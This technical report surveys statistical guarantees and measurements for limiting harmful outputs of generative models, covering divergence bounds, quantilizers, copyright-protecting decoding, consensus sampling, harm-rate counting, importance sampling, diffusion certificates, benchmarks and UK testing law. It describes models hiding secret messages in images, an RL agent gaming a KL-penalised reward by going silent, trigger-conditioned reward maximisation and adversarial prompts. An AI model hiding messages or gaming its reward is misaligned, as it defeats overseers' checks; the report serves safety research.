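Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the reference produces harmful output at a rate of h, a model within a TV of t from it therefore does so at a rate of at most h + t. With t = 0.01 and h close to zero, that is about 1 per cent, or 100,000 harmful images out of 10 million a day. A model that imitates the reference 99 per cent of the time and produces something harmful the rest of the time almost reaches this limit.

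In *SPOT*, Lee and colleagues prove the bound for any harm score between 0 and 1, such as a detector's rating, so harm doesn't need a yes-or-no definition. The average rating equals the average, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the probability that an image's rating reaches the threshold. Each of these probabilities differs by at most t between the two distributions, so the average ratings do too. The same inequality implies that lowering harm below the reference's level requires moving away from the reference. They apply the inequality to each prompt separately and edit only risky prompts, because a prompt whose harm rate is already below the target needs no change.

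A ratio bound is stricter. It requires the model to give each output at most c times the probability the reference gives it. Summing over all harmful outputs shows that the model's harm rate is at most c·h. With c = 2, that is two in a million, or 20 images a day. If the reference never produces anything harmful, neither does the model, which a TV bound above zero cannot guarantee.

Ratio bounds limit only increases in probability. A model could drop half of what the reference produces and double the probability of the rest. Its TV would be 0.5, but c would be only 2. By TV, this model is up to 50 times as far from the reference as the model in the first example, but its highest possible harm rate is about 5,000 times lower.

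The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) averages the logarithm of the ratio over the model's outputs. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Sorting all outputs into harmful and harmless can't increase the KL, by the data-processing inequality, so a model with harm rate a must have a KL of at least

a ln(a/h) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − h))

If the KL from the reference is 0.02 nats, a can be at most 0.29 per cent, about 2,900 times h. Such a large ratio on harmful outputs adds little to the average because so few outputs are harmful.

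The KL also depends on which distribution's outputs it averages over. Averaging over the reference's outputs instead, written KL(reference‖model), gives almost no weight to anything the reference rarely produces. A model with a value of 0.02 nats can then have a harm rate of about 2 per cent. Ordinary training on examples reduces this version of the KL, so a network that has learned to imitate a trusted source may satisfy only the weaker bound.

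| Closeness to a reference with h = one in a million | Highest possible harm rate | Harmful images in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound of 2 | 0.0002% | 20 |
| KL(model‖reference) of 0.02 nats | 0.29% | about 29,000 |
| TV of 0.01 | 1.0% | about 100,000 |
| KL(reference‖model) of 0.02 nats | 2.0% | about 200,000 |

If a ratio bound holds separately for every prompt, all three safety claims from the start of this report carry over from the reference to the model. A low harm rate, whether on ordinary prompts or on every prompt, rises by at most a factor of c, and a harm rate of zero stays at zero. A bound that holds only on average over prompts does not firmly limit harm on a single rare prompt.

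### Why FID gives none of these bounds

To use any of these results, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the TV, the KL or the ratio, and FID does not provide one. The Fréchet distance between the coin and the Gaussian is zero, but their TV is 1. No finite ratio bound holds for the coin either, because the Gaussian assigns zero probability to the coin's two values.

Replacing the Gaussian formula with the exact Wasserstein distance between feature distributions wouldn't help limit harm, because harmful images barely change that distance if their features are close to those of harmless ones. Even the exact total variation distance between feature distributions limits harm only if the features alone determine whether an image is harmful.

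FID measured against the original model's images is closer to the right comparison, because the reference is then a model's output. Lee and colleagues use it as a rough substitute for TV and acknowledge that it doesn't measure TV prompt by prompt.

### Small TV from samples alone

An evaluator might try to estimate TV directly by drawing many images from the model and from the reference. Suppose one model matches the reference exactly, and a second does the same except that a share ε of its outputs are harmful images that the reference never produces. The TV between the second model and the reference is ε. The chance that m draws from the second model contain none of the new images is

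(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−εm)

With 50,000 draws, the chance that none of the new images appear is 61 per cent if ε is one in 100,000 and 95 per cent if ε is one in a million. When none appear, the sample has the same distribution as one from the first model, so no feature extractor, distance or permutation test can tell the two models apart.

Showing that the TV is small is harder still. A model could store a trillion images drawn at random from the reference distribution and return one at random each time. If the reference distribution spreads over vastly more images than that, the TV is close to 1. But 50,000 draws from the model have only about a one in 800 chance of including a repeat, and without a repeat they are equivalent to 50,000 fresh draws from the reference. An evaluator who sees only samples would need far more of them, or some knowledge of how the model works, to certify even a moderate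 TV.

Small ratios and small KLs are no easier to certify this way, because one unseen kind of output can make both infinite. The methods below avoid this by enforcing the bound in the procedure that chooses outputs.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a ratio bound for software agents. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The problem is choosing the highest-scoring action when the score leaves out something people care about.

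Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

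Drawing ten actions from the base and keeping the best-scoring one gives the same factor. The chosen action can be harmful only if at least one of the ten is, and the chance of that is at most 10h.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The person choosing doesn't have to know which apple is rotten. But most of the apples have to be good, and the paper leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from.

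Lowering q improves the score of the chosen action but weakens the guarantee. The factors also multiply over a sequence of choices. An agent that picks each of 20 successive actions with q = 0.5 could make a harmful sequence about a million (2^20) times as likely, which uses up the whole margin when h is one in a million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues, on the other hand, that weaker optimization restricts an agent's planning everywhere and significantly reduces performance. It does not expect the method's benefits to justify its drawbacks.

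### Near access-freeness

Ratio bounds are unusually well suited to copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) base their choice of reference on the access condition, using for each copyrighted work a safe model trained without access to it.

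A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits. In the stronger version, the divergence is the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio of the model's probability for an output to the safe model's. Any event, including producing a close copy of the work, is then at most 2^k times as likely as under the safe model.

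A model that was not trained on a long passage has an extremely small chance of generating it. If that chance is 2^−300 and k is 100, the protected model copies the passage with a probability of at most 2^−200. But if h is one in a million, a k of 20 makes the bound useless, because 2^20 is more than a million. A value of k that gives strong protection for a novel may give none against violent images, which a model can produce without training on any particular picture.

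Vyas and colleagues also offer a version based on KL, which requires the logarithm of the ratio to stay near its average except with some small probability δ. The ceiling on any event's probability then increases by δ. If δ is 0.001, the guaranteed ceiling on the harm rate can't fall below 0.1 per cent, however safe the reference is.

Their method splits the training data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one part, trains a model on each part, and favours outputs that are reasonably probable under both models. In a demonstration, they added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10 and treated these pictures as the copyrighted works. Each model memorized one picture but did not generate the other, so neither picture was reasonably probable under both models.

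The guarantee has deliberate exceptions. If a user pastes copyrighted text into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it, so a near access-free model may as well. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

Other gaps are harder to accept. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. The definition limits what the model reveals in answer to one prompt, if the prompt doesn't depend on the training data. It gives no guarantee over many prompts, or for a single prompt that uses a work's unprotected ideas. If each answer could reveal three bits of a passage, 100 answers could reveal 300 bits, enough to reproduce the passage above.

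### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to existing language models. It pairs a capable "risky" model, which may have memorized copyrighted books, with a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Before generating each token, it mixes the two models' probabilities to stay as close as possible to the risky model without exceeding a limit on KL divergence from the safe one.

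The KL of a whole text is the sum of the average KLs at each step, so limits on the steps add up to a limit on the text. Steps where the models agree use little of the budget, and the unused part carries over to later steps. The method also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized, such as the opening of a famous novel.

Limiting only the total KL divergence from a safe model would give weak protection. Suppose the safe model would write a certain 300-word passage with probability e^−300. If no output could be more than e^20 times as likely as under the safe model, the probability of copying the passage would be at most e^−280. But a limit of 20 nats on the KL divergence could allow the model to copy it nearly 7 per cent of the time.

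The limits on individual steps are much stricter. If the passage has 300 steps, each with a probability of about 0.37 under the safe model, splitting 20 nats evenly across them lets each probability rise only to about 0.55. The chance of copying all 300 is then around e^−180. The method gives better protection than its overall KL guarantee suggests, and He and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee based on the largest ratio.

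The tests used six measures of overlap to assess copying from 16 copyrighted novels. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75 per cent of the gap between the risky model's copying and the safe model's, while keeping the text nearly as fluent and factual as before. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a risky one of 70 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long. The method needs both models' probabilities at every step, which some companies don't release. A byte-by-byte version works for pairs of models that split text differently.

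### Consensus sampling

Both methods above require knowing which model is safe. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) instead assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. They focus on harm that nobody can find by inspection, such as a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture.

The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
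2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. The unsafe one produces a certain harmful output half the time, while each safe one produces it once in a million times. The average of the two smallest probabilities is one in a million and the average of all three is about one in six, so when this output is proposed, the algorithm accepts it only about six times in a million. The output is proposed in about one round in six, so the algorithm returns it in about one round in a million, as rarely as a safe model would.

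In general, the chance that a round returns y is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to y. This can't exceed the average probability that the s safe models assign to y, whichever models those are. Summing over all harmful outputs and all R rounds gives a harm rate of at most R times the safe models' average harm rate. The proof works for any definition of harm, even one that nobody has written down.

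However, the algorithm returns nothing with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. It takes 44 rounds to bring this bound below 1 per cent, and the safety guarantee is then 44h.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 prompts with Janus-Pro, an image generator that works with codes and can therefore calculate an image's probability. Two of the three sources were ordinary versions of the model, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture.

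| Maximum rounds (R) | No image returned | Images with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Choosing a source at random would give a hidden number a third of the time. With only thirty prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate in each row extends up to 12 per cent. The test was also favourable to the algorithm, because the two ordinary sources had identical distributions and the third was easy to reject, as it gave a probability of 1 to its own picture. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check.

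Their synthetic test shows that consensus sampling works less well when the safe models aren't very safe. They hid secrets of 1 to 16 bits in strings of random bits. A safe source produces a one-bit secret by accident half the time, so consensus sampling did little to suppress it. Longer secrets were much rarer in the safe sources, and the algorithm suppressed them more strongly.

Independently trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, because each gives most of its probability to different wording, so the algorithm would almost always abstain. Overlap is easier to get on short answers such as yes or no. The method is also better suited to a fault planted in one model than to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks work on many models, and none of those models is a safe reference for that prompt.

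*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the frequent abstentions and proposes returning one of the rejected candidates after R rejections instead. This adds a term to the ceiling on harm, equal to the probability of R rejections, (1 − Z)^R, times the chance that the fallback output is harmful. The paper treats the term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with R. But with Z = 0.1 and R = 4, the fallback applies 66 per cent of the time. If one fallback output in ten were harmful, the fallback would add 6.6 percentage points to the harm rate, far more than the rest of the bound allows for safe models with h = one in a million.

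### The limits of KL penalties

Developers also routinely use KL when training language models. They train a model to earn a reward, often a prediction of how people will rate its answers, and penalize it for moving too far in KL from the base model it started as. They do this to keep the model from drifting to outputs where the reward is unreliable.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a gap in this reasoning. The base model only imitates people, so staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to them. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model takes it 1 per cent of the time. The base model is still a good imitation, with KL(people‖base) of about 0.01 nats. A trained model identical to the base has a KL of 0 from it, but its KL from the people is infinite.

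Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. Any such explanation fits past data equally well with the added rule "after a certain event that has never happened, maximize the reward". If the rule takes few bits to write, the imitator must give the altered explanation meaningful weight. An agent can then wait for the event and follow the rule, with a KL divergence from the imitator of roughly those few bits. This divergence doesn't grow with the time the agent spends maximizing the reward. More training data helps very slowly because simple new events keep occurring.

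The researchers looked for a similar pattern using two copies of the language model Mixtral. One played a student, and the other, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher whose reward depended on how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 word fragments, the teacher learned to say nothing, which made the student fall silent too. The teacher used much of the budget near the beginning, after which staying silent added little to the KL divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the same behaviour appeared less consistently.

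GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher's conversations to those of the 10-nat version about 85 per cent of the time and to those of the 20-nat version 89 per cent of the time. By the formula given earlier, an event with a reference probability of one in a million could happen up to 76 per cent of the time at 10 nats and every time at 20 nats.

A silent teacher is a mild failure, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and they did not show that behaviour with near-maximal reward is usually simple. The experiment does support the narrower point that an agent can use a limited KL budget to switch to behaviour that hardly ever appeared in the data.

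They also prove that a TV limit would be worse, even if the reference imitated people perfectly. An agent that maximizes reward within such a limit raises the probability only of actions with the highest possible reward. If harmful actions earn that reward, the agent will raise their probability by the full t, so the h + t ceiling becomes a realistic forecast.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) divide the reward into true usefulness and an error, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. Raising an output's probability from q to α increases the KL divergence from the base model by about α ln(α/q) nats, when α is small but much larger than q. A model can gain an average of 10 points of reward by producing outputs with an error of t points in a fraction 10/t of cases.

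If reward errors of size t have a base probability of 1/t², the gain in reward requires a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.00016 nats at t = 1,000,000. The model can then earn a much higher reward with almost no KL divergence and without becoming more useful. If extreme errors are exponentially rare, with probability e^−t, the required divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes the model more useful when errors are exponentially rare and independent of usefulness.

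"Catastrophic Goodhart" found that the open reward models it tested mostly appeared to have light-tailed errors, the safer kind. It also searched for text that would get an extreme reward from one of these models, Starling 7B. Producing the best text it found 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence from the reference model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The paper did not observe a catastrophic failure, but it warns that future rewards may have more extreme errors and that errors are probably not independent of usefulness. Its theorems concern usefulness, so they don't give a harm rate.

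Cohen and colleagues propose using a cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of people's behavior that remains plausible, and defers to a person with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than people are, so a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people themselves. Like consensus sampling, this method relies on the smallest probabilities and sometimes produces no output. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for large models.

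### What the guarantees require

The reference must have a low harm rate on the prompts the guarantee is meant to cover. For copyright, the training data can establish this, because a model without access to a book can reproduce it only by coincidence or from the prompt. No equally simple rule works for violence or nudity, since a model can produce harmful pictures by combining things it learned separately.

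A collection of harmless photographs cannot serve as the reference either. If the reference distribution is a random draw from that collection, every new picture has a reference probability of zero, so a ratio bound would allow the model to produce only copies of the collection. The reference must also give probability to new harmless outputs, which in practice means it has to be another generative model.

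Someone must also be able to enforce the bound. Anchored Decoding and consensus sampling require the models' probabilities for possible outputs, and a quantilizer requires control over sampling from its base distribution. Language models calculate suitable probabilities as they generate text, but a typical diffusion model doesn't readily supply the exact probability of a finished image. An outside evaluator who receives only finished images can't impose any of these bounds or confirm that the developer has done so.

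## Measuring harmful outputs directly

Similarity scores respond weakly to harm. Their best defence is that Inception's features cause this weakness, and that Inception could be replaced with a network trained to detect harm. In its simplest form, though, this change makes the similarity score redundant, because the new network can measure harmful outputs directly.

Suppose the extractor gives each output a single feature, 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Let a be the model's harm rate and h the share of harmful items in the reference set. With only two possible values, the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of features is

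TV = |a − h|

If the reference is harmless, h is 0 and the TV equals the model's harm rate, a. The Fréchet distance (FD) is also a. The model's feature has mean a and variance a(1 − a), and the reference's mean and variance are both 0, so FD = a² + a(1 − a) = a.

To calculate either distance, an evaluator labels every output and counts those labeled 1. The reference set adds no information to that count, and any harmful items in it would again worsen a harmless model's score. An evaluator who has the labels should report the count.

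### What a count can show

A count from a finite sample only limits the harm rate. The standard limits come from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to language models. The upper limit is the harm rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have only a small chance, usually 5 per cent, of occurring. If none of n outputs is harmful, the limit p solves

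(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 50,000 outputs, p is about 6 in 100,000, which is nearly the same as 3 divided by the number of outputs. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits the 5 per cent between an upper and a lower limit and would give an upper limit of 7.4 in 100,000 here. If five of the 50,000 outputs are harmful, the observed rate is 10 in 100,000 and the one-sided upper limit is 21 in 100,000.

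The table gives one-sided 95 per cent upper limits on the rate of harmful outputs when the evaluator finds none in the sample. The last two columns show these limits as the number of harmful outputs a day for a service that produces a million outputs a day.

| Outputs checked | Upper limit on the harm rate | Per day, perfect detector | Per day, detector that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 3,700 |
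| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 | 370 |
| 50,000 | 0.0060% | 60 | 75 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00010% | 1 | 1.2 |

Counting the harmful outputs among the 50,000 images that researchers generate for FID is a far more sensitive test for harm than FID itself. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, the sample contains five such outputs on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.7 per cent. In the earlier example, a harmful share ten times as large added only 0.00018 to the FD.

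### Detector error

The last column of the table shows the effect of missed cases. If a detector catches 80 per cent of harmful outputs, the rate of flagged outputs is at least 0.8 times the true harm rate. A limit of 6 in 100,000 on flagged outputs therefore allows a true rate of up to 6/0.8 = 7.5 in 100,000, or 75 harmful outputs a day.

False alarms cause a different kind of trouble. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs will flag about 500 in a harmless sample of 50,000. People can check those 500 by hand and discard the mistakes, but they can't recover the missed cases without looking through everything the detector passed. An evaluator could instead correct for both errors by calculation, with

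a = (q − f)/(s − f)

where q is the share of outputs flagged, s the share of harmful outputs that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. This works badly when harm is rare. If f is really 1.02 per cent and the evaluator believes it is 1.00 per cent, the estimated harm rate is too high by about 25 in 100,000, four times the limit that the count was supposed to establish.

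The 80 per cent catch rate is also estimated from a sample. If a detector caught 80 of 100 known harmful images, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72 per cent, which raises the limit to 8.3 in 100,000. Combining the two limits also lowers the guaranteed confidence from 95 to 90 per cent. The 100 known images must also resemble what the model produces. A detector that catches every photograph of a wound may miss every drawing of one, in which case its average catch rate is a poor estimate of how much it would catch from a model that produces drawings.

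### Repeated sampling of the same prompt

Counting harmful outputs gives an upper bound on the harm rate only for the distribution of prompts sampled. If a model generates 50,000 images from COCO captions and none are harmful, that bounds the harm rate for such captions, but not for prompts written to provoke harm. Those prompts need a separate test, with more than one output per prompt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five language models 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse. They used no jailbreaks. For each question, they generated one answer by always taking the most probable next word fragment, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Another language model, trained as a judge, labelled each answer as harmful or harmless.

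| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of questions to which the model gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A question counts even if the other 9,999 answers are refusals. The ranking of models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but this changed after 1,000 samples per question.

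Judge errors accumulate over so many samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of questions with only harmless answers would still appear to have a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. But Olmo-3-7B's rate was only 17.9 per cent, which would be very unlikely with that many errors, so judge errors probably don't explain most of Llama's 74.0 per cent, unless Llama's answers are harder for the judge to classify.

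### Importance sampling

The experiment required more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events. The evaluator samples from an altered model that produces harm often, then gives each harmful answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

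Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered model gives it half the time. Each appearance in the altered model's samples gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 samples, the answer appears about 500 times, so the weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0001, the original model's probability of giving the answer. If we instead drew 1,000 samples from the original model, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the answer never appeared.

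The researchers made the altered model by recording the target model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, taking the difference between the two averages, and adding it to the activity while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more likely. To limit how much the two models differed, they also mixed the altered model's probabilities with the original's, or let the altered model write only the first few word fragments. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

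An importance-sampling estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low. If the original model occasionally produces a kind of harm that the altered model almost never does, most runs will miss it, and the evaluator will have no sign that anything is missing. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators of commercial models don't have.

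Estimates that took less computation let Angell and colleagues test how much the wording of a question matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 harmless-looking ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of about 1.3 in ten million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28 per cent. The lower estimate is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, but the researchers confirmed that sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates turned up harmful answers sooner.

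A low harm rate on one wording is therefore poor evidence about another. The researchers instead treat the estimates for many questions as a sample and predict the worst case among questions they haven't tested. If one question in 1,000 has a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that 1,000 new questions include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Estimates from 30 per cent of the rewordings predicted the worst cases in the other 70 per cent well. This was an easy test, because the researchers split the rewordings at random, so different wordings of one question could appear in both groups, while real users may ask questions that resemble neither group.

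### Lower limits without sampling error

Counting and importance sampling can both give misleading estimates by chance. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower limit, free of sampling error, on the probability that a single prompt leads to a harmful output.

A language model's possible answers form a tree that branches at each word fragment. The algorithm follows branches that are fairly probable and that the model's internal activity suggests are likely to turn harmful. When a partial answer meets the definition of harm, the algorithm adds its exact probability to a running total and stops following that branch. Every continuation counts as harmful too, on the assumption that nothing written later can undo the harm. The total grows as the search continues but never exceeds the true probability of a harmful answer.

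In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank and limited computation to 1,000 word fragments. At one setting of the model's randomness, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer is at least 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same limit produced only about 35 answers, none of them harmful, so its interval for that probability was wide, from 0 to 10 per cent.

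A lower limit above zero on the probability of harmful output shows that a model can produce harm. However small the lower limit is, it can't show that the model is safe, because the actual probability could be higher. Calculating an upper limit the same way would require following harmless branches until they accounted for nearly all the probability, and there are far too many of them to follow.

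The limit is also only as good as the definition of harm. In an experiment about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three software names. One was Scapy, a general networking package, and the search found an answer that names Scapy after warning that hacking is illegal. The calculation is exact, but many readers wouldn't call that answer harmful.

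### Certificates for image models

Neither the tree search nor this form of importance sampling works for diffusion models, because they don't readily supply exact probabilities. Safety researchers have mostly attacked such models with adversarial prompts and reported how often the attacks succeed. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show that the success rate depends on how many queries the attacker makes. They attacked three versions of the image generator SD-Turbo, each with sexual content removed by a different method. With 100 queries, the success rate was zero for all three. With 10,000 queries, it was 8, 60 and 65 per cent, and it had not levelled off for any of them.

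Their alternative is a certificate, an upper limit on how often a removed concept reappears, at 99 per cent confidence. The researchers take the embeddings of prompts about the concept (the numbers that the text encoder produces) and shift them in a direction associated with that concept, which covers many possible wordings without writing them out. One classifier checks that a shifted embedding still carries the concept, and another looks for the concept in the resulting picture. The certificate adds up everything that could go wrong. For violent pictures from SDXL-Turbo, before any removal, the parts were:

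| Part of the limit | Size |
|---|---|
| Shifted embeddings that no longer registered as violent, all treated as failures | 26.8% |
| Pictures in which the classifier found violence | 15.8% |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier | 13.4% |
| Error rate of the picture classifier | 13.7% |
| Margins for sampling error | 4.0% |
| Total | 73.7% |

The classifier found violence in about one picture in six, but the certified upper bound is nearly three in four. Sampling more pictures would barely lower this bound, because the classifiers' errors add far more to it than the sampling margins do.

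Mansi and colleagues then tested six removal methods on two generators. For hateful, sexual and violent content combined, the average limits ranged from 16.8 to 71.1 per cent. Even the lowest limit is far too high to support a claim that harm is rare.

The certificates don't cap what an attacker can achieve, either. In 4 of 36 comparisons, an ordinary attack's success rate exceeded the certified limit. For the removal method MACE on SDXL-Turbo, for example, the limit for unsafe content was 32.5 per cent, but one attack succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time. The limit is still mathematically valid because it applies to an average over shifted embeddings, whereas an attacker looks for the worst prompt, which may lie elsewhere. Mansi and colleagues note that the successful attack prompts hardly made sense as language and that their method may have missed the region containing them.

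A more serious problem is that the proof assumes independent samples, but the researchers made their roughly 138,000 embeddings per concept by shifting just 600 prompts about 230 times each. Variants of one prompt are likely to behave alike. If only the prompts counted as independent, the sampling margins would total about 29 per cent instead of 4. The true figure probably lies in between, so the stated 99 per cent confidence isn't reliable.

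### Image-safety benchmarks

Evaluators who don't want to build their own test can use a benchmark that supplies both prompts and a detector. *T2ISafety*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, is one of the broadest. It includes 1,787 prompts for toxic content, such as violence and humiliation, and 646 for privacy, which covers public figures, identity documents and protected characters. Its detector, ImageGuard, was trained on 68,000 hand-labelled images.

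Li and colleagues report the accuracy of the detector, ImageGuard, as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful images that are flagged). On its own test set, where it also had to name the right category of harm, ImageGuard scored 0.779 for toxicity and 0.875 for privacy. On three datasets from other researchers, it scored between 0.683 and 0.704.

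Correcting a harm rate requires the detector's recall, which can't be calculated from an F1 score alone. An F1 of 0.689 is compatible with any recall from 53 to 100 per cent, depending on the precision. The 80 per cent recall assumed in the earlier calculation is therefore not pessimistic. Other detectors generalised worse. Multiheaded, for example, scored 0.942 on the collection its developers built and 0.175 on a collection of real photographs.

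ImageGuard classified 82.6 per cent of SDXL's pictures for the toxicity prompts as safe, compared with 52.7 per cent for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 60.0 per cent for a version of the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Chance could shift a rate based on 1,787 pictures by about 2 percentage points either way. Detector errors could shift it much further, and by different amounts for models with different styles.

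The choice of prompts affects the measured rate of harmful outputs even more than the choice of detector. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, ran six sets of prompts for pornographic images through five recent generators and used the same model to label all the pictures. FLUX.2-klein produced pornographic images for 1.2 per cent of the prompts in one set and 52.8 per cent in another, Ring-A-Bell, which consists of prompts optimized to defeat earlier models. Its rate on Ring-A-Bell was higher than that of three of the other four generators. On the paper's own prompts, which another model wrote by describing real images, FLUX.2-klein had the lowest rate of the five, 30.5 per cent. A claim that one generator is safer than another therefore means little unless it names the prompt set.

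A low harm rate can also result from incompetence. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) generated 82,880 images with two diffusion models from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family and five models that combined a language model with image generation. The diffusion models produced fewer unsafe images. To find out why, the researchers looked at the images generated from 50 prompts written in the slang of an online forum. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned garbled images 80 per cent of the time, and the study's detector of unsafe images classed 99.4 per cent of all garbled images from these prompts as safe. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, 75.5 per cent of the model's images were still garbled, so the cause was that the model mostly failed to understand the sentences, not a safety mechanism.

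Changing the language of the prompts had the same effect. Both diffusion models produced some unsafe images from a set of English prompts and none from a Chinese translation, because they couldn't handle Chinese. The zero count is correct, but it would be a bad prediction for the next version of either model, which may handle Chinese.

### Tests that the law restricts

To count harmful outputs, an evaluator has to generate them, and for some kinds of harm that is a crime. British law treats AI-generated child sexual abuse images much like any others, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without their consent has also been an offence since 6 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To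 Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*.

Keeping the results of a test can create a separate legal problem. From 6 November 2026, UK law prohibits possessing certain pornographic images, including ones that show strangulation. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI-generated images if a reasonable person would think they show real people. A person with a "legitimate reason" for having such an image has a defence, but must prove it.

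In November 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government proposed a defence for authorised testers, covering tests for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, though only some provisions came into force on 29 June (DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

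The Act gives a minister the power to make regulations that authorise testers, but it doesn't give developers a general right to test. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says this power can allow relevant organisations to possess generators of child abuse images for purposes such as finding out what a model can do. An organisation without authorisation can't rely on the defence.

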